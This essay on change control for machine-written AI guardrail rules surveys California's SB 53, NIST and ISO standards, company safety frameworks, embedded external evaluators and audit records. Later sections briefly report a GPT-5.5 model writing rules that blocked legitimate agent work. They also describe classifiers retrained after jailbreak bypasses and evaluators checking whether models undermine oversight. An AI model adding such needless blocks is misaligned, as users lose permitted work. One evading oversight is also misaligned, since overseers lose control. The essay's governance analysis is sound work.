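California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It applies most strictly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year. Within 30 days of making a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended in 2026 to resemble California's law, has a similar rule and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

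The public therefore learns only about changes to the framework, and only after the company has made them. For example, a framework might promise that classifiers will block help with biological weapons. The company could retrain those classifiers every day, making them much stricter or laxer, without changing the framework.

SB 53 could still make human approval enforceable, because it requires a large developer to follow its own framework. If the framework promised that a named officer would approve every change to a safeguard, that promise would become a legal duty, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But this also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague about individual changes, since the company would then have no such duty to violate.

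### Change control in security and management standards

Security engineers have written more precise rules. NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of safeguards for information systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Federal agencies have to use it, and many companies choose to. Three of its controls deal directly with changes:

- CM-3 requires an organisation to review each proposed change of the types it controls, approve or reject it with explicit regard to security and privacy, and keep a record of the decision. A body such as a change board oversees the process.
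- CM-4 requires an analysis of a change's likely effects before anyone implements it.
- CM-5 requires limits on who can make changes. An optional addition requires two people to authorise particular kinds of change.

Of these texts, CM-3 comes closest to requiring human sign-off. But the organisation decides which types of change CM-3 covers, so a supplier could exclude guardrail rules by treating them as data, as CrowdStrike did with its detection rules. CM-5 may matter more for machine-written rules, because it can deny the model that writes them access to the live system, as Uber's process does.

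The NIST catalogue also supports the case for speed. Control SI-3, on malicious software, requires organisations to update their protection automatically when new releases become available, in line with their own change procedures. NIST evidently considers automatic updates compatible with change control, as long as somebody has approved the arrangement. This is a good but imperfect precedent for guardrails, because an organisation that installs such updates relies on the vendor to have tested them, while a guardrail supplier is itself the vendor and has to do that testing.

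ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is voluntary and less specific about approval. Clause 8.1 requires an organisation to control planned changes and review the consequences of unintended ones. The standard's main addition is that an organisation proposing a significant change must reassess the system's effects on individuals, groups and society as well as the risks to itself. A security review of the gambling rule might find nothing wrong, but this wider assessment should at least lead reviewers to ask what happens to people who want to block their own payments.

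### Company frameworks

The leading AI companies name people or committees to approve major safety decisions, but these decisions are mostly about models. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's abilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders then decide, and a board committee can overrule them. The process applies to launches and to changes in how OpenAI deploys a model that make the earlier review of safeguards inapplicable. A weekly filter update would go through this process only if somebody judged that it made the earlier review inapplicable.

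The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model's risks are acceptable. A governance body must accept the safety case before the company launches a model with certain dangerous abilities. The company expects to revise safeguards after launch, and sends material revisions of the safety case back for review. The framework therefore assigns an approver to changes that weaken the overall argument, but not to other changes.

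Anthropic's equivalent post is the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is old by now, but it shows unusually clearly how a safeguard changes from day to day. When somebody finds a way around the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, a language model writes variations on the attack and Anthropic trains a new classifier on them. Making the classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and testing takes one or two hours, but putting it into production can take days.

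In a trial on about 16,000 prompts, this method cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%, but it raised false blocks on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expected to fix this with more harmless training examples. The report does not name who decides whether, until then, the drop in successful attacks justifies the extra false blocks. The Responsible Scaling Officer considers the safeguards before Anthropic releases a significantly different model or offers an existing one in a new product. If the company learns of a change that could materially weaken its case for safety, the officer has 30 days to investigate and act, enough time to make hundreds of classifiers at 40 minutes each.

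Anthropic has since rewritten its policy around regular Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models. These may show that a safeguard has weakened, but they are too infrequent and too general to serve as approval for a particular update.

*Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, a commentary on the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, claims that a US agency reviewed and approved the thresholds of the model's cybersecurity filters before the suspension ended. The commentary calls this de facto regulation, because Anthropic could previously loosen its filters as a product decision. If the account is accurate, the approval came through a private negotiation, without published criteria or an obvious procedure for the next change.

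Accountability at OpenAI also extends beyond its managers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, points out that agreements with state attorneys general left the company's nonprofit parent in control of safety and security when OpenAI restructured. The group argues that the nonprofit must therefore answer for decisions that employees made during a recent incident, including whether to supervise an unreleased model and how soon to resume testing. On that view, the nonprofit's leaders have a reason to find out who makes such decisions, because they are accountable even for ones they may never have seen.

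### What embedded assessors may see

Outsiders can't normally check whether a company follows its own change procedures. This began to change in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI let independent assessors into their offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued for this in September. Testing a finished model doesn't reveal the many risks that depend on the procedures and controls around it, such as monitors that don't cover every deployment or Anthropic's missing filters for contractors.

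Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. The Ukrainian journalist Sizov (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in a few defined categories, including customer data and model architecture. METR may disclose any such removal and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

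These terms are much better than the earlier ones, under which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have blocked their review entirely, although it removed nothing. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, Anthropic also shared extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models had been low, but it publicly disagreed with Anthropic on another point, since it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

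OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and sets rules for scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Two of the assessors have described their terms:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, no end date announced | Six people for four months | Staff on site for six weeks |
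| What they examine | Anthropic's models, safety practices and risk management | Whether models try to undermine their own oversight, in training, testing and internal use | OpenAI's internal tests of alignment after training |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope | Limited to the pilot |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises findings for both the company and the public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access, so critics had expected more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements don't fulfil that pledge. Safety researchers say much the same in NPR's *OpenAI announces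 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The difference in scope affects whether assessors can check changes to safety rules. METR's team could presumably ask to see the history of a classifier at Anthropic and who approved each version, but a team that examines alignment tests for six weeks may have no reason or right to open that record. None of the assessors is there mainly to look for requests that a rule wrongly blocked, and Anthropic can keep those requests out of a published report because they are customer data.

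Embedded assessors such as the METR team can only report what they find. Their reports may help establish who is responsible for a bad rule, but the assessors don't approve rules and aren't accountable for them. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change its behaviour.

### A record for a rule that nobody wrote

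When a person writes a rule, customers and regulators can ask that person why. A model that writes one may be able to produce an explanation, but nobody can dismiss it, fine it or make it compensate a customer. Somebody else has to answer, and to do that they need a record made at the time. For the gambling rule, the record might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The bank's complaint of March 3, with 30 examples, and the analyst who confirmed it |
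| Author | The exact version of the model, its instructions and the engineer who ran it |
| Evidence | Misses and false blocks for each group of customers, every known regression, and the version of the test set |
| Approver | The reviewer's name, what the reviewer saw, how long the review took and any objections |
| Expiry | June 3, unless a named owner renews the rule |

Suppose a customer complains that the assistant wouldn't help him block gambling payments on his own card. The supplier can use the record to find the rule that stopped him and see that the tests included no requests like his. The fault is then in the test set, and the person responsible for it can add such requests before the next update. Without the record, the supplier might fix only this case and make the same mistake when a customer asks to block alcohol purchases.

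If a model version writes rules that stop agents from finishing legitimate work, as GPT-5.5 did in one of the HARD experiments, the supplier can use the author field to find all the other rules it wrote. The expiry date ensures that somebody is still responsible for the rule after its approver changes jobs.

Existing standards and laws only partly cover change control for automatically generated safety rules. Control AU-3 in NIST's catalogue of security controls requires audit records to establish what happened, when and where, the source and outcome, and who or what was involved. It doesn't require the reason for a change or an expiry date. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep their technical documentation for ten years, which would help an investigator but doesn't ensure that old rules are removed.

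If a supplier releases updates under a plan, nobody approves the individual rule, and the approver field should show this, for example by giving the plan's version and the name of the person who authorised it. That person can reasonably answer for a rule they never saw, just as American chief executives certify company accounts they didn't prepare. But those executives are also legally responsible for the controls that produce the accounts, and they can face penalties for a false certificate. Naming someone on a change plan would mean little unless they had similar duties.

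### Whether a signature adds scrutiny

Human sign-off may also make matters worse. Suppose the supplier gives a junior analyst 50 machine-written rules to approve each day. In eight hours, the analyst has less than ten minutes for each, and a manager complains whenever the queue grows. When a rule fails, the company can cite the analyst's approval, although the manager decided how much attention each rule would get. Customers may trust the guardrail more because a person has approved every rule, and engineers may put less effort into the tests. This is a serious objection to making sign-off compulsory for everything, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment rarely refused a dangerous command.

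A good record weakens the objection because it shows the conditions under which the analyst gave approval, as well as the analyst's name. If it shows 50 approvals a day and no refusals in six months, an investigator has grounds to question the manager before the analyst. The supplier generally remains liable for its product, whoever signed the form.

The company keeps the record, though, and can make the review look more thorough than it was. An analyst can leave a rule open on the screen for ten minutes without reading it, and a lawyer can advise managers to raise doubts by phone rather than in writing. Outside assessors could catch some of this if they were allowed to choose records at random and interview the people named in them. A company that fears lawsuits may also write down less, which is a reason for laws to specify what the record must include, at a minimum.

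If reviewers have no time to read a rule or no power to refuse it, an honest record would leave out their names. It could instead read "Released automatically under plan 4, which the head of safety authorised", so that a regulator knows whom to question. Being named also gives the head of safety a personal reason to care about the tests.
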